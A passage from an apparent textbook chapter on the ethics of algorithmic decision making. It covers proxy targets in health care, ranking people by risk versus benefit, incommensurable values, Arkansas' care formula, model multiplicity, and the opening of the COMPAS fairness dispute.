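Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group accounted for less of the total cost, but for almost the same share of avoidable costs. The models trained to predict total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions all performed reasonably well on all three outcomes, so a developer could have defended any of them.

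The study is better known for another pair of figures, 17.7% and 46.5%, which are the Black share of patients above the original algorithm's 97th percentile before and after a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above that line with sicker Black patients from below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. Because the simulation used the patients' recorded health, it shows how large the disparity was, rather than what a model with a new target would achieve.

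Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment, but they corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

There were sensible reasons to predict cost. The programmes are partly meant to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, add that health systems collect much of their data for billing, which makes cost a natural thing to predict. But even a hospital that cared only about money had reason to predict avoidable costs rather than total costs, because the programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies and they increase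 spending on things like primary care.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same patients, inputs and training process.

### Checking a target against its purpose

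Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, and the health-care case shows why checking only one is not enough. Cost has face validity as a measure of need, meaning it looks plausible, because sicker people usually cost more to treat. It does worse on content validity, which requires a measure to capture the whole construct and nothing else. Cost also reflects access to care, which a developer could have noticed before training the model.

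Testing other aspects of validity requires data. Convergent validity is agreement with measures that researchers have already validated. Agreement among several tools that all predict cost would be falsely reassuring here, because they share the same flaw. Discriminant validity fails when a measure picks up some other construct. Only 18% of the selected patients were Black, which was suspicious given how much worse Black Americans' health is on average. Predictive validity is whether scores match facts outside the model that should vary with the construct. Here, patients with equal scores had unequal health. Hypothesis validity, which is closely related, is whether the measurements support substantive hypotheses about the construct. The last aspect, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people use the measure. In this case, an existing gap in health care grew wider.

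*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* is less hopeful about such checks, arguing that a conventional validity test would have approved cost as a reliable measure of how much care people use. The disagreement depends on what the tester means to measure, because cost is a good measure of use but a poor measure of need. A validity test can therefore catch the mistake only after someone has said that the programme exists to meet need. Statistical tools have the same limitation. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests a method called AEquity, which used 1,024 patients' records to identify the least biased of the three targets above. AEquity helps people choose among recorded outcomes, but they have to propose those outcomes first.

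### Predicting who will fail and finding whom help would reach

Even an accurate measure of need might have been the wrong target. The health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme, and assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs. That assumption may be false, because some people are too ill for extra appointments to make much difference, while others at moderate risk could avoid a crisis with a little help.

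Now let Y be a bad outcome. Y(0) is still the outcome without help, and Y(1) is the outcome with it. A ranking by risk uses E[Y(0) | X], and a ranking by benefit uses E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], the amount by which help would reduce the risk for people with features X. Suppose a college has two places on a tutoring scheme and four students who might drop out.

| Student | Risk without tutoring | Risk with tutoring | Reduction |
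|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Ben | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Cara | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Dev | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

The college tutors Ada and Ben if it ranks students by risk, and Cara and Dev if it ranks them by benefit. Without tutoring, it would expect 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.4 students to drop out. Tutoring Ada and Ben lowers this to 2.25, and tutoring Cara and Dev lowers it to 1.9. The risk forecasts in the table are exactly right, so the college can't eliminate this difference by predicting risk more accurately.

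Liu and colleagues describe a similar real case, a US scheme that required people to attend employment services if a model predicted that they would claim unemployment benefits for a long time. Researchers studying it forecast this better than other states did, but found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. In Cook County, Illinois, officials used risk scores to recommend which defendants to supervise before trial, mostly by electronic monitoring. Liu and colleagues' exploratory estimates suggest that supervision prevented more missed court dates among riskier defendants, but that its effect differed considerably by race. A cut-off based on risk would therefore put some people under surveillance for relatively little gain.

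Ranking people by benefit is harder than ranking them by risk, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without help. To estimate the benefit, an institution needs a randomised trial, or past cases in which similar people did and did not receive help for reasons unrelated to how they would have fared. Predicting risk still requires records of what happens without help, a problem that Zhang and Coston call decision dependency.

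There can also be moral reasons to rank by risk. A college might think that Ada has the strongest claim to a tutor because she is the worst off, even if tutoring Cara would achieve six times as much. Liu and colleagues accept that such reasons can be good, but want institutions to state them openly as moral reasons instead of assuming that the neediest people would also benefit most from help.

The word "benefit" also does not specify whose benefit counts. Passi and Barocas describe American universities that estimate how strongly a discount would affect each applicant's decision to enrol. A university can split a $20,000 scholarship for one poor student into four smaller awards for richer students, who then pay the rest of their fees and bring in an extra $240,000 over four years. Like the college that tutors Cara and Dev, the university is choosing people by the effect of its intervention,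 but the outcome it wants to change is its own income.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some decisions need only a forecast. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare a person who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella with an official who faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. The person with the umbrella needs to know how likely rain is, but the official needs to know whether rain dances cause rain.

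They make the contrast precise with a payoff π that depends on a decision X₀ and an outcome Y. Changing the decision changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct effect of the decision, such as how much drier the umbrella keeps someone. Its size depends on Y, since an umbrella is useful only in the rain, so the person has to predict Y. The term ∂Y/∂X₀ is the effect of the decision on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal evidence. This effect is zero for an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't change the weather, but it is all that matters for a rain dance, which has no other use.

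Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement for patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mostly for older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for someone who will die soon afterwards. They trained a model on 65,395 patients to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery, and tested it on another 32,695. Among the 10% of test patients with the highest predicted risk, 24.2% died in that period. They estimate that giving those operations to eligible patients with a typical risk instead would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million.

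About three-quarters of the patients who lost their place would have survived the year, however, so the policy still requires a judgement about how bad it is to postpone an operation that would have helped. It also relies on causal assumptions. If the riskiest patients were also in the most pain, for example, they might gain more from each month of relief. Kleinberg and colleagues found that signs of likely benefit, such as visits to a doctor about joint pain, did not vary much with predicted mortality.

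Kleinberg and colleagues believe such problems are common, and list bail, choosing teachers, inspecting restaurants, lending and finding young people at high risk. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) reply that few real decisions are like taking an umbrella. In their review of applications, they found none in which an institution could identify the best intervention without causal modelling, and they think some of the problems on that list clearly require it. A city can find the young people most at risk, for instance, without knowing which programme would help them.

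Looking at the action rather than the field can settle part of this dispute. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that prediction is enough for targeting only when some action improves the outcome for everyone. A large cash payment to people about to become homeless might come close to meeting that condition, if it nearly always works. In bail decisions, the same risk score can inform two actions, detention and supervised release. Detention prevents most offences while it lasts, so its immediate effect needs little estimating, although it severely restricts liberty and may make later offending more likely. The effect of supervised release varies with the person and the programme, and a risk score doesn't measure it.

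Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about a person can change what happens to them. Suppose 60% of patients of a certain type survive with an intensive treatment and 20% without it, and that a quarter of them received it in the past. The records then show 30% survival. If a hospital now withholds the treatment from everyone whose predicted survival is below 40%, survival in this group falls to 20%, which makes the low prediction seem even more justified. For this reason, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* argues that hospitals should judge such models mainly by how they change treatment and outcomes, rather than by how well they predict.

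### Better predictions or more places

An institution can spend money on improving its model or on helping more people. In the tutoring example, the risk forecasts are already exact, so work on them would prevent no more dropouts. If the college ranks students by risk, adding a third place would give Cara a tutor and prevent an expected 0.3 dropouts. Keeping two places but ranking by benefit instead would prevent slightly more, 0.35. After that switch, a third place would go to Ben and prevent only 0.1. With four places, every student gets a tutor and the ranking no longer matters.

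Choosing well therefore matters most when places are scarce and people differ greatly in how much they would benefit. If tutoring reduced every student's risk by the same amount, the college would gain nothing from choosing among them, and each extra place would do as much good as the last. Adding places would not help if the tutoring didn't work for anyone.

The evidence on social predictions gives some support to spending on places. Liu and colleagues report that simple models, including some that use only neighbourhood or district information, often predict social outcomes nearly as well as complex ones and cost much less to run. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out found that it had little or no effect on their success. But in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised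 graduation rates by seven percentage points. The trial tested the advice and the data together, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

Housing is plainly in short supply. Many American cities have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to rank homeless people by vulnerability. Each assessment takes a caseworker about an hour and includes sensitive questions about the person's history. Liu and colleagues report that the tool never received extra resources for use at scale, and that its developer now wants cities to phase it out after evaluations found that it missed some people's vulnerability. They also point out that adding resources may sometimes serve a policy's goals better than refining who gets the existing ones, and that prediction tools can lend legitimacy to policies that keep resources scarce.

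But an algorithm can also be very cheap for what it achieves. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found large benefits at no net cost to the government in all four. If that holds for a particular tool, buying it needn't take money from tutors or housing, and the savings could pay for more of them. Ludwig and colleagues recommend more research and careful evaluation, and don't conclude that governments should necessarily expand these tools.

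## Can morally important qualities be reduced to numbers?

The hospital that used cost as a measure of need already had a better measure in its records. Kasirzadeh raises a harder case, in which something important about a person is missing because no number could express it. The neural networks she discusses work only with numbers. She argues that a company that lets such a network decide about Nora has therefore assumed that everything relevant to the job can be expressed in numbers.

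People who object to reducing a person to numbers may mean different things. They may think that some qualities can't be measured, or that the qualities can be measured but not traded against each other on one scale. They may think that measuring a quality changes it, or that nobody should be judged by the statistics of a group. These objections need to be assessed separately, because a reply to one often doesn't answer the others.

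### Dignity and a speeding charge

Kasirzadeh imagines an institution that believes Nora's dignity is relevant to the decision and incommensurable with her recorded features, meaning the two have no common measure. Such an institution would not accept an explanation of her rejection that mentioned only those features, however accurate.

It is less clear what the institution should do instead. On Immanuel Kant's account of dignity, the best known, everyone has it equally. If so, dignity can't help a company choose between Nora and another applicant, because it doesn't change their ranking. But it may limit how the company treats all applicants. The company might owe each of them a reason, for example, or a chance to correct mistakes. Dignity then works as a constraint on the decision, which the company can obey without measuring anything.

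Kasirzadeh's other example is a real court case. In 2019 Victor Coella, aged 96, appeared before Judge Frank Caprio in Providence, Rhode Island, charged with speeding near a school. He said he had been driving his 63-year-old son, who had cancer, to the doctor. According to HuffPost's *Judge Tosses Speeding Ticket Of 96-Year-Old Man Caring For Son With Cancer*, Caprio told him "You are a good man" and dismissed the charge. Kasirzadeh doubts that a neural network could represent the goodness of a man. Following the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, she distinguishes reckoning, the calculation that algorithms do, from judgement, which requires ethical commitment and a grasp of the situation.

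Coella's age, his son's illness and the purpose of the trip seem to have moved Caprio, and a court could record all three on a form. A system without a field for medical journeys would miss the last one, but its designers could add the field. Language models have also weakened the objection since 2019, because they can process a driver's explanation in his own words.

It is harder to write down how much those facts should count, and Caprio didn't. A 40-year-old with the same excuse might have had to pay, and so might Coella before a stricter judge. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* treats this kind of inconsistency as one form of arbitrary decision making.

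Kasirzadeh's claim about what a company assumes is also slightly too strong. A company can accept that other things matter but think they are too expensive to find out, or it can leave them to a recruiter who sees the score. In the second case, the company relies on the recruiter not to defer to the score.

### Apple pie, lemon sorbet and a scholarship

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two main ways philosophers use "incommensurable". In the weaker sense, people can rank two things but can't say how much better one is. For instance, oatmeal may clearly be a better breakfast than cereal, but not by any particular amount. In the stronger sense, which the philosopher Joseph Raz used, people can't rank the two things because neither is better and they aren't equally good.

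The weaker kind still lets us pick the best option from a list, because that takes only a ranking. But it makes setting a threshold difficult, because the formula requires a figure for how much worse one error is than the other.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Hard Choices* that some options are "on a par", meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they aren't equal. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, explains her argument with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, where all that matters is how they taste to the person choosing. She tries both and finds neither tastier. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it better than the other. But she may prefer pie with whipped cream to plain pie and still not find it tastier than the sorbet, in which case the plain pie and the sorbet weren't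 equal. Chang doesn't think ignorance explains this, because the chooser has tasted both and is the authority on her own taste.

No single score can represent these judgements. Let u be a function that gives each dessert a number. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so if neither dessert is better, then u(pie) = u(sorbet). Since cream improves the pie,

u(pie with cream) > u(pie) = u(sorbet)

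and the pie with cream has to beat the sorbet, which contradicts what the chooser said. Goodman points out that every use of machine learning needs an objective function that produces one number. He concludes that there are hard choices that AI "cannot, and should not, resolve".

Not everyone accepts parity. The philosopher John Broome, for example, has argued that "better than" is simply vague in such cases, as "bald" is for a man with thinning hair. But a single score runs into difficulty even if Chang is wrong. Suppose a university has one scholarship and two goals, rewarding merit and meeting need, and marks each applicant out of 100 on both. It combines the marks using a weight w between 0 and 1:

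score = w × merit + (1 − w) × need

| Applicant | Merit | Need | Score if merit counts for 70% | Score if merit counts for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ella | 90 | 40 | 75 | 55 |
| Farid | 60 | 80 | 66 | 74 |
| Gus | 55 | 35 | 49 | 41 |

Ella wins if merit gets more than 4/7 of the weight, or about 57%, and Farid wins if it gets less. The university can't work out the right weight from the marks. Even equal weights aren't neutral, because their effect depends on the units. With equal weights, Farid beats Ella by 70 to 65. If the university had marked need out of 50, halving everyone's need mark, Ella would have won by 55 to 50.

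Gus loses at any weight because he is behind both others on both goals. Ella and Farid are each Pareto optimal, meaning that no other applicant does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, argue that fairness is the question of which Pareto optimal outcome to choose, so optimization can't answer it. They would rely more on prohibitions and quick correction, as legal systems do, than on one measure of success. They accept that a single objective can be enough for a simple task such as vacuuming a floor.

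However, a computer doesn't have to produce one number. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that algorithms can compare unlike things if there is a "covering value", the respect in which they are compared, and if parity is an allowed result. The university's program could rank one applicant above another only when every reasonable weight gives that order. Suppose the staff agree only that merit should count for between 40% and 70%. At 40% Farid leads by 72 to 60, and at 70% Ella leads by 75 to 66, so the program reports no winner. If Ella's merit mark rises to 92, Farid still leads by 72 to 60.8 at the lower weight, so the program again reports no winner. Ordinary arithmetic can therefore reproduce the pattern of the pie and the whipped cream. Goodman has found a limit on single objective functions, but other kinds of program can avoid it.

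The university must still give the scholarship to someone. Chang thinks a person facing a hard choice can commit to one option, and that this commitment gives her a reason to choose it. Goodman adds that only people can make such commitments, including to one idea of fairness over another, and that a machine can then apply them. This account is attractive for someone choosing a career but less convincing when the choice affects other people, because the university's commitment to merit gives Farid no obvious reason to accept the result. He might have more reason to accept weights that the university had published in advance, or a random draw between him and Ella.

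Chang now leads a publicly funded project on how AI systems should handle hard choices in areas such as recruitment and criminal justice (Oxford Faculty of Law, *The Parity Model*). She proposes building systems that recognise these choices and pass them to a person.

### When people respond to the measure

The textbook chapter gives the example of a program that marks essays higher for sophisticated vocabulary. Its marks may be close to teachers', because better writers tend to use such words. But once pupils find out, they can add long words without improving their arguments. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found similar behaviour among American law schools, some of which moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores to rise in a magazine's rankings.

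People can also respond to a measure in good ways. Some car insurers charge less to drivers who install a black box that records how they drive, which gives those drivers a reason to take more care. The insurer wants careful driving for its own sake, in a way that a teacher does not want long words. How much harm measuring does therefore depends on what is measured and what people can gain by changing it.

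Raz argued that having a few things, such as a friendship, partly consists in refusing to treat them as exchangeable for money, so a person who would name a price for a friendship doesn't really have it. This may be a reason never to score how much parents love their children, but it has little bearing on a loan application, where the bank and the applicant are already discussing money.

### Judging one driver by 10,000 others

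Kasirzadeh also objects that statistics describe groups, while a decision affects one person. Suppose, for example, that 8% of people with red sports cars crash each year, independently of one another. Among 10,000 of them, the share who crash will usually be within about half a percentage point of 8%, so an insurer can predict its total costs well, but not which drivers will crash. Kasirzadeh asks why a high probability should justify a decision about an individual, though she accepts that people make such inferences all the time.

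A highly skilled driver with a red sports car might demand that the insurer judge her as an individual. The textbook chapter sets out the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's reply that it is hard to say what this would mean. The insurer can estimate her risk only by comparing her with other people. If she installs a black box, the insurer compares her with drivers who brake and corner as she does, which is a better comparison but still a generalisation. She really wants the insurer to consider more of the relevant facts. Caprio presumably generalised too, from a belief that a man who still looks after his sick son at 96 is a good man.

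Schauer also thinks decision-makers may stop collecting facts when the cost of more information exceeds its benefit. The chapter accepts that there must be a limit, but objects to how institutions may calculate it. People can often supply a missing fact with little effort, but an automated process may give them no way to do so. An institution that weighs only its own costs and benefits will also tend to stop too early for the person it is judging.

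Schauer's reply works better for insurance than for blame. Philosophers of law discuss a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The chance that a randomly chosen spectator didn't pay is 50.1%, which is more likely than not, the usual standard of proof in a civil case. Yet few people think a court should order that spectator to pay. An eyewitness can also be wrong, and trusting one involves a generalisation about eyewitnesses. But an eyewitness's report depends on what this spectator did, whereas the attendance figures would be almost the same either way. Unlike a high insurance premium, a fine or prison sentence follows an accusation, which is why defendants such as Eric Loomis in Wisconsin have demanded an individualised sentence.

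### Why institutions under suspicion prefer numbers

Institutions rely heavily on numbers even when the numbers leave a lot out. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to them when outsiders distrust their judgement. A calculation lets officials make a decision while seeming only to report a result. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed detailed cost-benefit analysis while rival agencies and other opponents were attacking its projects. French state engineers, who had more prestige and security, could rely more on their own judgement.

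The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens use the word "commensuration" for converting different qualities into a common measure, as the university did with merit and need. They stress that this takes work, and that it can make whatever doesn't fit the measure look irrelevant.

Arkansas is an unusually clear example. Until 2016, nurses there had discretion over how many hours of home care a disabled person received through Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. The state then merged two programmes into one, ARChoices, and began using a formula that sorted people into groups, each with its own allowance of hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says the federal agency overseeing Medicaid approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would use an "objective tool".

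In May 2018 a state judge barred Arkansas from using the formula because it had not given the public enough notice. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented seven people in the programme, said the state could go back to nurses' discretion. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in June 2018 that a federal official had written in response that his agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion." A lawyer for Legal Aid answered that federal rules did not require an algorithm, and that nurses had previously used an electronic assessment while keeping their discretion. The official treated a nurse's decision as subjective and the formula as objective, although people in government had also chosen how many hours each group would get.

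### What a stated weight makes possible

Defenders of decision algorithms can point out that institutions were putting numbers on moral matters long before machine learning. Examiners give marks for originality, and courts award money for pain. In England and Wales, the parents of a child killed by someone's negligence can claim a fixed sum for bereavement, which the government raised to £15,120 in 2020. Compensation requires a figure, and people can use one without believing that it measures the loss or what the child was worth.

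People can also dispute a published number, as they did with Philadelphia's ten-to-one ratio. US federal judges consult a published table that recommends a sentence range based on the seriousness of the offence and the person's criminal history. For an offence at level 20, it recommends 33 to 41 months for someone with little or no record and 70 to 87 months for someone with the most serious record. Anyone who objects to giving a record that much weight can see from the table that it more than doubles the recommended sentence.

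A committee that avoids numbers still makes a trade-off. If it picks Ella over Farid after a discussion, it has acted as though merit should count for at least 57%, even if nobody mentioned a weight. The textbook chapter describes research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, whose rules put veterans ahead of households with especially high rents for their income, even though helping those households seems closer to the basic purpose of housing assistance. The authorities may have meant to favour veterans, but they rarely made their reasons explicit when deliberating. Naming a target variable would have forced them to say what they wanted.

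This is a strong reply to the claim that moral qualities can't be traded off against each other on one scale, because people who refuse to state a weight still end up applying one. But it holds only if people can read the weights and if the facts they care about have been given weights.

Arkansas did not meet the first of these conditions. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide to the dispute, describes an algorithm 16 pages long. The director of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they couldn't explain it and knew of no one in the department who could. In a federal trial, the department's software and the system's founder produced different results for the same person. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the people affected alleged that the change had cut their hours by 43% on average, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary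 order in their favour. Clearer documents and better training could fix much of this.

The difficulty was different for the amputee whose assessor recorded no foot problems because of the amputation. A missing foot is easy to see and count, so it could have been measured. Doubling the care the state allowed for foot problems wouldn't have helped this person, because none were recorded. The assessor knew why the answer was misleading. Before 2016 a nurse could have used that knowledge when setting the hours of care, but the formula had no input for it.

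Arkansas could add a question about amputation, but designers can only add questions about situations they have thought of. For other situations, someone needs the authority to depart from the result, as judges can depart from a sentencing table if they give reasons. This restores some of the discretion that the federal official refused to approve, but requires a written reason that others can check.

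A case in Nebraska suggests that a right of appeal isn't enough if the same formula decides the appeal. The National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* describes a lawsuit by Nicholas Bessey over an assessment from the same family of tools. In January 2026 the state's health department upheld a cut to his care budget, although he had pointed out wrong answers in his assessment, including some about his health conditions and medications. The department said in its order that he had not shown that changing any of them would affect his funding level. Bessey wants the court to make the state use an objective assessment process that complies with state law and due process, not to end measurement altogether.

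## Is the most accurate model a neutral choice?

An institution that is tired of arguing about weights and targets may choose the model that makes the fewest mistakes. This choice still involves a value judgement, because it counts a false positive and a false negative as equally bad. Even people who accept that judgement will usually find that many models are about equally accurate but make their mistakes about different people and different groups.

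### Two models that are each 90% accurate

Suppose Nora's employer tests two models on 1,000 past recruits, and each is right about 900 of them. If the models make the same 100 mistakes, they agree about everyone, but if each is wrong about a different 100 people, they disagree about 200. Researchers use the term model multiplicity when many models are nearly equally accurate but treat particular people differently.

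Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) prove a general version of this limit in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. If the best model has an error rate of R, and a competitor's error rate is at most ε higher, the two disagree about at most 2R + ε of the people. The limit falls as the best model improves, so better data leaves less room for multiplicity. They also construct a case with 100 people and four models, each wrong about a different 25. No model of the same simple type does better, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of them. Yet every person's prediction depends on which one the developer picks.

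Marx and colleagues measured how much this matters in eight sets of US criminal justice records. They counted a model as a competitor if its error rate was within one percentage point of the best, since such a small difference on past cases doesn't show which model will do better on new ones. In records of defendants from Broward County, Florida, switching from the best model to one particular competitor changed the prediction for 17% of people. For 44%, at least one competitor disagreed with the best model. That share ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets. In the Broward data on violent offences, the choice of model could change the prediction for 73% of Black defendants, compared with 37% of white defendants.

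The 44% comes from a deliberate search for any model that would change a person's prediction, so it doesn't estimate how often two ordinary teams would disagree. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 models with a standard statistical package, the figure was 10%. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that a small number of models can be enough to get closer to the full extent of disagreement without an exhaustive search, if developers vary the training data as well as the models' settings.

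In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found less disagreement among possible replacements for RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to inform decisions on parole and prison conditions. They built 78 models with similar performance and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people. All 78 agreed about nearly 70%, so the choice of model could change the prediction for about three people in ten. The models gave very different weights to the features, but mostly disagreed about people close to the threshold. The models also had to meet extra conditions, such as never raising someone's score for progress in rehabilitation, which may explain some of the agreement.

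Models that give identical yes-or-no answers can still give different probabilities. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives a constructed example in which one model estimates a person's risk at 9.3% and a competing model estimates it at 40%. An official who flags people with a risk of 20% or more would flag this person only when using the second model.

The Catalan study also shows that choosing a model by accuracy alone can favour one that misses most of the people who return to prison. The existing version of RisCanvi was right for 71.5% of the people released in 2019, slightly more than any replacement in the comparison, but it failed to identify 84% of those who returned. Only 29% of the group returned, so a model that predicted no returns would have been right for 71%. Singh and Castillo preferred balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rates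 for people who returned and people who didn't. The existing tool scored 55% on that measure and the replacements about 70%. The institution has to decide which measure of accuracy to use before it can look for the most accurate model.

### Looking for a less discriminatory model

Multiplicity also lets institutions choose a model whose errors fall more evenly across groups without losing accuracy. Suppose one of the employer's two models wrongly rejects 70 women and 30 men, and the other wrongly rejects 50 of each. Both are 90% accurate, so the employer can't use accuracy to justify choosing the first.

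This argument fits the US legal doctrine of disparate impact, which covers practices that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group. As *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains, a firm can justify such a practice by showing that it serves a legitimate purpose. The person suing can then point to an alternative that would serve the purpose equally well with less disparity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that firms should have to look for these alternatives before they use a model in employment, housing or credit. Putting this duty on the firm is practical because a rejected applicant usually has neither the training data nor the models that the firm discarded.

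A search of this kind needs fresh data. In Singh and Castillo's training records, the largest gap in false positive rates between any two groups was 30 percentage points for their basic models and 14 for the method they recommend. Among people released in 2019, the gaps were 2.5 and 0.5 points. Most of the disparity that the method reduced in the training records was absent from the 2019 data even with the basic models.

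The search usually doesn't end with a single model either. Marx and colleagues looked among the competing models in the Broward data for those with the most equal accuracy between Black defendants and everyone else, and 102 models were still within one point of the best. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites research in which requiring fairness between groups made models' predictions for individuals differ more. A firm may also find a model that discriminates much less but is half a point less accurate, and it then has to decide how much accuracy it is willing to give up. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reasonably concludes that developers who can choose among models in this way should have to explain their choice.

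### When every employer uses the same model

Someone a model rejected may feel wronged if they learn that an equally accurate model would have accepted them. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) calls this problem the "crisis of justifiability", a phrase from earlier work by Emily Black and colleagues.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman doubt that one arbitrary rejection wrongs anybody. An employer that interviews only people who enjoy puns is probably bad at finding staff. But Creel and Hellman see no general duty to pursue one's own aims efficiently, so an applicant can't demand a better rule for the employer's sake. Rejecting someone because of race does wrong that person, because it is discriminatory, even if it serves the employer's aims.

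They think the situation changes when many institutions use the same rule. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same three employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the employers' mistakes are independent, about one person is turned away by all three. If all three use the same model, they turn away the same 100 people. Each employer is equally accurate in both cases, and the total number of wrongful rejections is still 300. Checks for group fairness could miss this difference, because those 100 people could include equal shares of men and women.

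Creel and Hellman object to shutting people out of a large part of the job or credit market. Both arbitrary and well-founded rules can do this, but a well-founded rule has some benefit to set against the harm. How common such exclusion is depends on how much employers' models overlap. Many large US companies buy screening software from the same vendor, but a vendor may fit a separate model for each client. The argument that isolated arbitrary decisions are harmless applies much better to employers and lenders than to courts, which owe defendants a reasoned decision.

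### Lotteries and the benefit of the doubt

Randomizing decisions is one way to prevent the same people from being rejected everywhere. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues that institutions should often do this when they have too few jobs, loans or places for everyone. An employer could, for example, pick one of ten equally good models at random for each applicant. Someone whom nine of the models would accept then has a 90% chance of being accepted. This reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all, because the procedure's expected accuracy is the average of the ten models' accuracies. Jain and colleagues add that decision-makers who always choose the same candidates can't learn how others would have done.

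Singh and Castillo, however, cite evidence that those affected often dislike randomisation. A rejected applicant who asks for a reason would learn that the decision was partly luck, and would have to trust that the employer made the draw and did not repeat it. Combining the votes of all ten models avoids the lottery but makes the result harder to explain. If every employer combined the same ten models, they would also all reject the same people again.

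For prisoners, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with their basic models, the rule cut the false positive rate from 43% to 28% and raised accuracy from 65% to 71%, but it also raised the false negative rate from 17% to 31%. Part of the gain in accuracy probably comes from the training records. For recent years these included only people who had already returned to prison, so 55% of the training cases were returns, compared with 29% of the people released in 2019. Models trained on such records tend to predict too many returns, and a lenient rule offsets that.

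Leniency is also a judgement about how to weigh a needless restriction against a missed offender, as Singh and Castillo acknowledge when they describe the harm to public safety. Nor is leniency enough when places are limited. If 80 applicants each satisfy at least one model and there are 50 vacancies, the employer still has to turn away 30, and a lottery may be the fairest way to choose them.

### ProPublica and the maker of COMPAS

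The best-known argument about how errors differ between groups concerns COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County with arrests over the next two years, treating a score of 5 or more as higher risk. The table uses the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

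| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |
| False positive rate: share rated higher risk among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share rated low risk among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Share with a new arrest among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

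ProPublica emphasised the false positive and false negative rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher-risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely to have been rated low-risk. Accuracy was similar for the two groups, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed these differences.

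Northpointe relied on the last row. Among defendants rated higher-risk, 41% of white defendants and 37% of Black defendants had no new arrest, so the rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups and was, if anything, slightly harsher on white defendants. Other defenders of the tool pointed to its calibration. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that, among defendants with a score of 7, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

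ProPublica's and Northpointe's measures divide the same number by different totals. There were 805 Black defendants with a higher-risk rating and no new arrest. ProPublica divided this number by the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, which gives 45%. Northpointe's measure divides it by the 2,174 Black defendants with a higher-risk rating, which gives 37%.

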